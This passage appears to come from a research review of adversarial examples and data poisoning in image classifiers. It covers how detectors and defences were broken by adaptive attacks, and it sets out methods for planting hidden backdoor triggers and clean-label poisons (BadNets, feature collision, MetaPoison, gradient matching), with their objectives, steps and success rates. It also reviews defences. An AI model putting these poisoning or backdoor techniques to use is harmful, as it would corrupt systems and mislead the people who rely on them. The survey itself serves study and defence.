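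Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. One added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the eleven-label network directly, aiming for an ordinary digit label, and succeeded every time. The average size of the change, measured in ℓ2 distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Where the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single function and attacked that. This function had an extra score that was highest exactly when the detector would have flagged the image.

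Attacks of this kind defeated all ten defenses. Five defenses added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the altered images that succeeded looked the same as the originals.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* why so many defences looked good at first. They examined the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design denied the attacker a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place.

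Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding when running the network but substituted a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than Mądry's method without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

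Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers thought it would be "computationally impossible" to attack the full range of random choices. Athalye's team averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and their attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences and found that seven worked by making it hard for attackers to get useful gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training: Mądry's, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and a related method whose designers had reported about 16% when attackers could change each pixel half as much.

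*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defences, bringing the total to thirty in three papers, not counting distillation. That total doesn't show how often defences fail, because Tramèr's team chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas. The ICLR group gives a better estimate, since it included every accepted defence of its type, and seven of the nine failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same record and still finds no satisfactory defence. It reports that adversarial training continues to resist new attacks but is hard to scale up and does not carry over to other kinds of change.

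### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Biggio's team had already seen in 2013 that a network can look robust because the attack used to test it is weak. After later defences were broken, researchers made it a rule to test each new defence with an attack designed for it. A defence that defeats every published attack may still be weak, because those attacks were designed with other defences in mind.

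Athalye and colleagues call this an adaptive attack. The attacker builds it after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is restricted only by the limits of the threat model. One working attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack works.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, turned the rule into a guide in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They based it on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, stated in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design. A defender may keep a small secret, like a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output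 from the observed one.

The guide also lists checks for whether an attack failed for reasons other than the model's robustness. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. Allowing larger changes to the image should never make the attack less successful, and allowing unlimited changes should always make it succeed. A white-box attack, which has full access to the model, should do at least as well as an attack without that access. The published results for thermometer encoding had failed this last check. Its designers' white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for another network left it with only 67%.

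Measured robustness also depends on how the results of several attacks are combined. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The true figure is zero, because a real attacker could try both on each image.

Adaptive testing spread quickly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Yet the thirteen defences they attacked came from that last period, and almost all had passed some kind of adaptive test. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering what kind of attack would suit their own. Tramèr's team needed no new techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If so, a robustness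 score depends partly on the skill and persistence of whoever tried to lower it, and designers have little incentive to try hard to lower their own scores.

### Who needs an invisible change?

By 2018, well over fifty papers had studied an attacker who receives a random test image and may only make changes with a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker who needed the change to be invisible, and they sorted attackers by what each must preserve. Some must keep the content recognisable, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement. Others, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, may submit anything.

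Papers often justified this research with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer's group pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for a natural image that the model gets wrong. Many defences make this easier by increasing errors on unaltered images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of them, compared with 4.8% for a network with ordinary training, so an attacker trying images at random would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

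Robustness to small changes also did not extend to larger ones that leave the content clear. Gilmer's group tested Mądry's MNIST network, which no one had yet broken with changes of the size it was trained to resist. They altered only background pixels, by any amount, and the network's accuracy fell to zero, though people could still read every digit. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

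Goodfellow co-authored this critique but disagreed with part of it. He argued that counting errors on a standard test set is also unrealistic, because an attacker looks for errors that are easy to find and repeat, however rare they are. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. If the ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, then by Mądry's figures adversarial training reduces total errors once about 15% of inputs come from an attacker with exactly these powers. Few systems face that many, though a spam filter may. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although in security they are seldom equally harmful.

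According to the same paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small-norm attacks as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem, and they did not carry over.

### The case for small changes

Carlini and colleagues accepted much of this. They called the small-norm threat model highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but still thought it a useful exercise. They argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, although resisting small changes does not guarantee that it will withstand one.

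This holds whenever a realistic attacker could also make the small change. Someone uploading a banned picture can crop it, draw on it or shift each pixel by 8 levels, so a filter that fails on the shifted pixels is unsafe. It is less clear that this holds when the attacker has to work through a camera or can't alter bytes freely without breaking a program. A necessary test may still be a poor guide to what comes after it, as the zero on altered backgrounds shows.

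A fixed norm and budget also allow exact comparison. Two laboratories can attack the same network under the same limit and find out whose attack is stronger. Without such a limit, nobody could have shown that thirty defences fell short of their claims. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regret that work on language models lacks this precision, since researchers there can't easily bound the attacker or define success. They also report that the toy problem itself remains largely unsolved. Gilmer's group had been more critical, observing that a clear score attracts a great many papers and that later work kept proving the reported scores wrong.

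The remaining argument for studying these changes doesn't depend on attackers. On some image tasks machines match or beat people on ordinary pictures, yet a change that people barely notice can leave a machine doing no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as evidence that people and machines reach their answers in different ways, and they propose robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Some altered images also fool people who have very little time to look, but the gap between people and machines is still enormous. Searching for the worst case also exposes failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to research done for such reasons, and suggested that more researchers present their work as a contribution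 to machine learning instead of security.

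## 2017 to 2021: poisoned training images that look normal

In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov poisoned a digit classifier with an image of a 7 labelled "1", but could not say how an attacker would get a trusted person to give it that label. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers got round this problem by leaving the labels correct and changing the pictures by amounts meant to be too small for a labeller to notice. They borrowed the methods for making these changes from research on evasion, and eventually adopted its usual limit of 8/255 as well. Most of the new attacks planted backdoors or targeted single images, while attacks on the general accuracy of deep networks developed separately.

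### Visible triggers and wrong labels

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did not try to hide their triggers. In their first scenario, the attacker is an outside firm that trains a network for a customer. The firm copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and trains the network on both the originals and the copies. The customer never sees the copies, so they don't need to look normal.

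A network trained this way on handwritten digits misread more than 99% of the digits that had a small bright mark in the corner. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues then tested photographs of American road signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the networks classified 90% to 94% of the stop signs that had it as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained on clean data. The team also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

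An attacker who has to add pictures to somebody else's dataset is in a weaker position, because someone may inspect them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily an inspector could find such pictures. They poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a trigger and a false label, then ranked all 50,000 by their loss under a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images, since a mislabelled picture should have a high loss. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. Several of the poisoned images near the top were plainly mislabelled.

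The simplest remedy, putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants, did not work. Even when a quarter of a class's training images had the trigger, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class in ten. If a network can already recognise a bird from the rest of the picture, the trigger does little to lower the loss, so training does not make the network depend on it.

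### Evasion as a tool for poisoning

Turner and colleagues therefore made the rest of the picture harder to learn from. They took a correctly labelled training image and, as an evader would, used projected gradient descent to find the small change that most raised the loss of a separate network they had already trained. They then added the trigger to the altered picture and put it in the training set with its correct label. A person still sees a bird, but much of the picture's content now points a network towards some other class, which leaves the trigger as the most reliable sign of the label "bird". The network learns to rely on the trigger and later classifies any image containing it as a bird.

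The training records support this explanation. When the team removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so it had not learned to recognise them by their content. Replacing the adversarial change with a little random noise also helped the attack, but a lot of noise hurt it. The team explained that heavy noise leaves no content for the trigger to override. A network trained on such images learns to use the trigger only when an image contains nothing else it can use, which does not help the attacker when the photograph is clear.

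The ℓ2 limit was 300 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 5 levels per value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers themselves judged that the labels still fitted every image they inspected. Poisoning 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, gave a success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes.

Those 75 images had a conspicuous black-and-white pattern in one corner. Developers routinely crop and flip training images at random, and this often hid or moved the pattern, making the attack almost useless. Turner and colleagues therefore put the pattern in all four corners. They also made it fainter, shifting the pixels under it by only 16 levels, but the attack then needed about 300 poisoned images.

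The attacker can use a faint trigger in the training data, where labellers might notice a bold one, and then switch to a stronger version once the system is in use, provided that nobody inspects the inputs. Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time on test images, the full black-and-white version worked almost every time.

### A frog with the features of an aeroplane

Targeted poisoning has no trigger, because the attacker never alters the image the model is meant to misclassify. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang attacked one chosen test image at a time using influence functions. These functions estimate, without retraining, how a small change to a training example would alter the trained model's loss on a given test image. Koh and Liang used the estimates to choose changes to training images of at most 2 levels per pixel value.

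Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a more direct method. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane, t, as a frog. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a frog, b, and solves

choose x to minimise ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

h(x) stands for the picture's features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. The first term brings the poisoned picture's features close to the aeroplane's, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between the two. The search starts from b and alternates between a gradient step towards the aeroplane's features and a step back towards the frog's pixels.

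A clean network would classify the resulting picture as an aeroplane, so it is an adversarial example. A labeller sees a frog and labels it "frog". The network then has to learn that this point among the aeroplanes is a frog. If the class boundary moves far enough to include it, the real aeroplane next to it is classified as a frog too. This method is called feature collision.

The attack works best on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network someone else trained, freezes most of it and retrains only the last layer for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish built this way and trained on 900 images of each. They made 1,099 attempts, each adding one poisoned image to the training set and targeting a different test image. Every attempt succeeded, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's attack on the same task. Overall accuracy, normally 99.5%,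 fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

The task favoured the attacker because the retrained layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples. It could therefore fit practically any set of labels, including a poisoned image whose label didn't match its features. When the researchers instead retrained every layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned image failed. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again, while the target aeroplane stayed where it was in feature space and the decision boundary hardly moved.

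To prevent this, the attack used about 50 poisons made from different base pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. It succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. For aeroplanes that were already hard for the network to classify, the rate was 70%. All of these tests continued training an already trained network for ten epochs. Such a network is easier to attack than one trained from random parameters.

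A 30% overlay can shift a pixel by up to 76 levels, more than nine times the usual evasion budget. Shafahi and colleagues found that the overlay was often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's small images, though it became noticeable at 50%. They argued that a reviewer who did not know the target and did not see the poisons side by side would probably not flag them. That standard is sensible for a labeller, who has no original to compare with, but the images would fail the standard applied to evasion.

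### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

Feature collision relies on the victim's features staying roughly as the attacker found them. A network trained from scratch has no features at the start, and the attacker does not know its random starting parameters. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to treating poisoning as a two-level problem. Following the victim's whole training run was too expensive, so they looked only two steps ahead:

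1. Train 24 networks to different stages, from the first epoch to later ones.
2. Give a copy of each network two training steps on data that includes the poisons.
3. Measure how far each copy still is from giving the target the false label.
4. Trace this back through the two steps to the pixels of the poisons, and adjust them to bring the false label closer.
5. Move the 24 networks on by an epoch, restart any that have finished, and repeat, 60 times in all.

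Poisons made using networks at many stages of training push the victim's network in a direction useful to the attacker, whenever they come up in its training. When only one network was used, the poisons fitted its parameters and did not work on others.

The poisoning changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, plus a slight overall shift in colour. When the poisoned pictures made up 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. Poisons made by feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, they got the false label more than 15% of the time.

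Someone could also use the method to submit altered photographs of himself so that a face recognition system later fails to identify him. In a version of this attack with birds and aeroplanes, the network misclassified the target in 95% to 100% of trials, but the attacker had altered 10% of the training data, which in CIFAR-10 is every picture in the target's class.

### Matching the gradient

Geiping and colleagues found a cheaper method in *Witches' Brew*. An attacker who could mislabel data would simply add the target to the training set with the false label, and each training step on it would move the parameters towards the mistake. Their attack looks for correctly labelled pictures that move the parameters in nearly the same direction:

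choose small changes to the poisons to maximise the cosine of the angle between
(a) the gradient of the loss on the target with its false label, and
(b) the sum of the gradients of the loss on the poisons with their true labels

Both gradients are taken with respect to the network's parameters. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way. For any positive cosine, a small enough gradient step that lowers the loss on the poisons also lowers the loss on the false label. If the two gradients stay aligned throughout training, the victim's network will learn the attacker's false label as it learns the dataset.

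The attack computes the alignment between the two gradients for one trained network and cannot guarantee it for the parameters the victim's network will pass through during training. In the team's measurements, the alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned run and was negative in a clean one. The attacker also has to allow for random cropping and flipping. An attack that ignored them succeeded every time against a victim who did not use them, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. Applying similar random changes while making the poisons raised the latter success rate to 91%.

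On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. It was the first such attack to work on the full ImageNet dataset of over a million photographs. Poisoning one image in 2,000 there, with a budget of 8/255, produced the chosen mistake 80% of the time in a standard network trained from scratch. Making the poisons took under four hours on one graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. These percentages are rather uncertain because each experiment used only ten targets, with several networks trained for each.

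The attack was less successful in a test on Google's service. The team used a perturbation budget of 32/255, which makes the changes to the images easy to see, and the model ranked the false label first in one run out of five.

### The same attacks under common conditions

Companies had begun to worry about poisoning by 2020, when Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations and found that they feared it significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. The survey did not measure how often poisoning happens. Published success rates were also a poor guide to the danger, because each team had tested its attack under different conditions.

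In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created four attacks in roughly their original settings, with random targets and 100 trials each, and got success rates of 69% to 92%. Then they changed one condition at a time. Random cropping and flipping lowered the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and that of a related attack from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right lowered the success rate of feature collision to 7%. An attacker who wants a system to overlook a particular car would therefore need to know almost exactly how the car will appear in the picture.

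Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly altered. One poisoned cat was unrecognisable, and an aeroplane altered under a limit of 25.5/255 was covered in noise. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore applied the 8/255 limit from evasion research to every attack, and used the same training methods and random targets throughout. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could poison 1% of the images. For transfer learning, the frozen part of the network had been trained on a different dataset, as it usually would be in practice.

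| Attack | Success in roughly its original setting | Transfer learning, network known to the attacker | Transfer learning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (poisons surround the target's features) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope (the same, with the target near the centre) | not re-created | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
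| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (feature collision with images that have the trigger) | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | not re-created | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Most attacks' success rates fell sharply, and only gradient matching remained a serious threat to networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues later raised its success rate on this benchmark to 41% by making poisons on six networks of three designs. Poisons made on a single design had succeeded 45% of the time against that design but only 8% of the time against the least similar one.

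The low scores for backdoors partly reflect the new rules. The 8-level limit also applied to the trigger in the training images, making it at most half as strong as the faintest trigger that Turner's team reported testing. A real attacker has to satisfy a labeller, who might accept a stronger trigger. The fall for feature collision is harder to blame on the rules, since any attacker who does not control the training would normally face cropping, flipping and an unfamiliar network.

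Reporting the poisoned share of the training set is also not enough to make two experiments comparable. When the team kept that share at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates varied considerably, with no consistent pattern.

### Can people find the poisons?

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested human inspection directly. People were good at finding poisoned images with false labels, and far better than automated methods, though they still missed many. When only the picture had changed, they did little better than chance. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *META-SIFT* study had 48 professional annotators look at images from 16 attacks, and that they missed more than 86% of the poisons whose labels were intact. The attackers' claim that such images pass inspection therefore seems right in general, although some early examples were plainly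 distorted.

In many datasets, nobody inspects the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention one dataset of about 9 million examples and another of 233 million, and suggest that getting past automated filters may matter more to an attacker than fooling people. Geiping and colleagues found that a network's features for gradient-matching poisons were spread much like those for clean images, so filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing. Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much effect, weakened the attack, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

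Many other defences compare the training data with a small reference set that the defender believes to be clean. They can be extremely sensitive to mistakes in that set. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, one detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. People can hardly tell these poisoned images from clean ones, so a defender who chooses the reference set by eye is likely to include a poisoned image.

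SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, also uses a reference set but includes known poisons in it. For CIFAR-10 the set has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on other pictures, measures how similar each training image is to each of the 22. The image's score is then

score = (total similarity weight of the known poisons) / (total similarity weight of all 22)

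and the defender removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The weights rise steeply with similarity. An image equally similar to all 22 would score only 0.09, so to be removed it must be much closer to the two poisons than to the clean images.

Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100%. SAGE cut both to at most 5%, or one success in 20 trials. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons while removing under 2% of the training data. An older defence, EPIC, held gradient matching to a similar 5% to 10%, but it removed about 40% of the images and caught only about 60 of the 500 poisons. With SAGE, however, accuracy in the gradient-matching tests fell from about 95% to 90%, a surprisingly large drop for so few missing images.

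SAGE did less well against four newer clean-label backdoors, cutting their success rates from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. One competing defence, FLARE, cut all four to about 10% or less, but the resulting classifier was right on only about half of ordinary pictures.

Requiring two confirmed poisons is demanding, because professional annotators often miss such images. Han and colleagues expect forensic investigation to supply them, which may be realistic after an attack is discovered but is less so before. They also didn't test what happens if one of the supposedly clean references is poisoned.

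They also did not test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner used this kind of test in 2017 to break all ten detectors of adversarial examples they examined. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two known examples would reveal less about the rest, but this would weaken each poison somewhat. It is still unknown by how much.

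## 2018 to 2021: evidence that the two attacks exploit the same weakness

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups looked for a common cause behind poisoning and evasion attacks. Poisoners had borrowed gradient methods and the 8/255 limit from evasion research, but they could have done so even if the two attacks had nothing deeper in common. The groups found that the same properties of a classifier affect how much damage each attack does, and that ordinary adversarial examples are a powerful poison when added to a training set with their correct labels.

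### When an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who can't see the victim's model attacks a substitute and hopes that the result carries over. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked when it does, and wrote evasion and poisoning as a single problem:

choose x′, within the allowed changes to x, to maximise A(x′)

In evasion, A is the model's loss on the altered input x′. In availability poisoning, x′ is a training point, and A is the victim's loss on clean validation data after training on a set that includes x′. A step-by-step gradient search like the one Biggio's team had used on SVMs works for both attacks.

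For small changes the loss is nearly linear. If the attacker moves x a distance ε (in ℓ2) along the substitute's gradient, the victim's loss rises by about

ε × S × R

S is the size of the victim's gradient with respect to x, and R is the cosine of the angle between the victim's gradient and the substitute's. With R = 1, the attacker increases the victim's loss as much as someone with full access to the victim could, and with R = 0.3, by 30% as much. The same formula covers poisoning once the validation loss replaces the loss on x′. A third measure, V, is the variance of the substitute's loss at a given point when it is trained on different samples of data. If V is large, the loss peak that the attack finds may exist only in that one substitute.

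Demontis and colleagues tested both attacks on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, evasion on Android malware detectors, and poisoning on face recognition. For each learning algorithm, they trained one version with strong regularisation (a penalty that makes the classifier smoother) and one with weak regularisation. The weakly regularised versions had larger gradients, and both attacks harmed them more. Both attacks also transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned.

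For evasion, the best substitute was usually a smooth, strongly regularised one, even when the attacker had only a fifth as much data to train it on. Poisoning worked better with a substitute regularised about as strongly as the victim, because V mattered less and alignment mattered more. An evader can therefore succeed while knowing very little about the victim, but a poisoner gains from finding out how the victim is trained. On the face data, the choice of substitute made no significant difference, probably because the training sets had only 300 images. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to evade on digits with small changes to all the pixels, but were fairly resistant to poisoning.

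The formula is weak evidence for a common weakness, since it would hold for almost any small attack on a smooth function. The finding that strong regularisation reduced the damage from both attacks is stronger evidence. But the poisoning experiments computed their poisons on simple models, and neural networks mostly withstood poisons made on smooth linear models. Demontis and colleagues called efficient availability poisoning of neural networks an open problem.

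### What a network can learn from mislabelled pictures

Gradient alignment leaves open why two separately trained models should have similar gradients at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason, based on a strange experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a wrong class and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
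3. Give the altered image the wrong class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal ones.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a dog that appears unchanged might be labelled "frog". The changes to each image had an ℓ2 size of 0.5, or about 2 levels per pixel value if spread evenly. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the wrong classes at random, the network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for the mislabelled images and 96.6% for normal training.

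They also ran a version in which every image in a class had the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network could fit these training labels perfectly by recognising the objects in the images, but it would then call normal dogs frogs and get nearly every test image wrong. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must have learned from the tiny changes.

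Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the changes contain patterns that really do occur in normal pictures of the wrong class. They called such patterns non-robust features. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function u that turns an image into a number:

u is useful if the average of y·u(x) is above zero
u is robustly useful if the average of the minimum of y·u(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is also above zero

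A non-robust feature helps a network classify normal inputs, but an attacker can make it misleading with a small change to the input. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.01 in every cat picture and −0.01 in every dog picture, and an attacker can shift the measurement by 0.03. A network can use the texture to classify every normal picture correctly, but the attacker can flip the sign of the measurement in all of them. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on normal pictures, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over the texture.

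Two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same textures, which would explain why their gradients align and why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the mislabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

They also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network. This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

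### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

The small changes to the mislabelled images might have added faint traces of features that people do use. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear classifier given only robust features. When trained on the images with random wrong labels, it classified 23.5% of normal test images correctly, so such traces explain part of that result. When trained on the images with fixed wrong labels, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% result from the fixed wrong labels is therefore safer evidence, although the figure is lower.

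Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious objection. He built adversarial examples that contained no useful features, using an attack that pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten others, trained on the same data, correct. With a perturbation size of 8/255, these examples fooled the network under attack 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran labelled his images with their wrong classes and trained a network on them, it classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly.

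He also invented a task in which, he argued, no pattern is fragile. The network has to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. This weakness came from the training, not from any useful pattern in the images.

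The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing the bugs in networks will not get rid of them all. They added that Nakkiran's images neither transferred to other networks nor worked as training data, as they would expect of images without useful features.

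The reply is fair, but it leaves open how many ordinary adversarial examples are of each kind. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether adversarial examples made for the original also changed the copies' answers. With very small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful examples affected only the attacked network, but with larger budgets most affected the copies too. The two kinds also behaved differently when the team randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images. Ordinary adversarial examples made at 16/255 kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while those built not to transfer returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

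Researchers still disagree about what non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features help much less when a network learns from pictures without labels, and regard them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to networks storing more features than they have neurons. The stored features overlap, so an attacker can change one a lot by changing many others slightly. On their account, the mislabelled images work as training data because the changes made to them contain overlapping combinations of useful features. The disagreement matters little for poisoning, because both groups accept that ordinary training on labelled images picks up these patterns.

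### Poisoning every training image

In 2019 Feng, Cai and Zhou, in *Learning to Confuse*, attacked the general accuracy of neural networks by altering the whole training set. They had in mind an organisation that agrees to release data for research but doesn't want anyone to train a good model on it. Their attack trains a second network, a noise generator, which takes a picture and returns a change within the budget:

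1. Train an imaginary victim from scratch on the altered pictures, recording its parameters at every step.
2. Return to each recorded step and calculate how the victim's next update depends on the generator's noise.
3. Adjust the generator so that the update leaves the victim with a higher loss on clean pictures.
4. Start again with a new victim, for 500 rounds in all.

With a budget of 0.032, slightly more than 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. A budget of 0.3, which allows much more visible changes, reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.32% to 0.25%. Random forests and SVMs trained on the altered digits also did badly.

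To find out what the victim network had learned, Feng and colleagues tested it on the noise for each test picture without the picture itself. It still gave the picture's correct label 95% of the time for digits and 73% for CIFAR-10. The network had learned to use the noise as a label, so it could fit the training data without learning much about the pictures. It must also have learned something false about digits, because it got only 0.25% of clean test digits right, and guessing would get about 10%. In another run, Feng and colleagues tried to make the network classify each digit as the next one up, and it did so 79.7% of the time.

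Nakkiran pointed out in an addendum to his objection that the mislabelling experiment already implied a simpler attack. A network trained on birds altered towards "cat" and labelled "cat" learns to recognise normal cats. If the same pictures are instead given their correct label, "bird", the network should learn the cat patterns as signs of a bird and call normal cats birds. From the 43.7% result, he calculated that a poisoner could make a network give the chosen wrong answer 43.7% of the time, using only correct labels and changes nobody would see.

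### Adversarial examples as poison

Two years later, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tried this at full scale in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Their poisoner can alter every training image by up to 8/255 per pixel value, but does not know the victim's network design, starting parameters or training procedure. The victim trains a new network from scratch on the altered images with their true labels.

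Fowl and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by leaving the victim's training run out:

choose each δ to maximise L(f*(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f* is a network that the poisoner has already trained on clean data and no longer changes. The poisoner therefore solves the same problem as the evader, but for training images. The team solved it with 250 steps of projected gradient descent. They also tried a class-targeted version, which pushes all the images of one class towards the same wrong class. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images when the victim uses a standard network design called ResNet-18.

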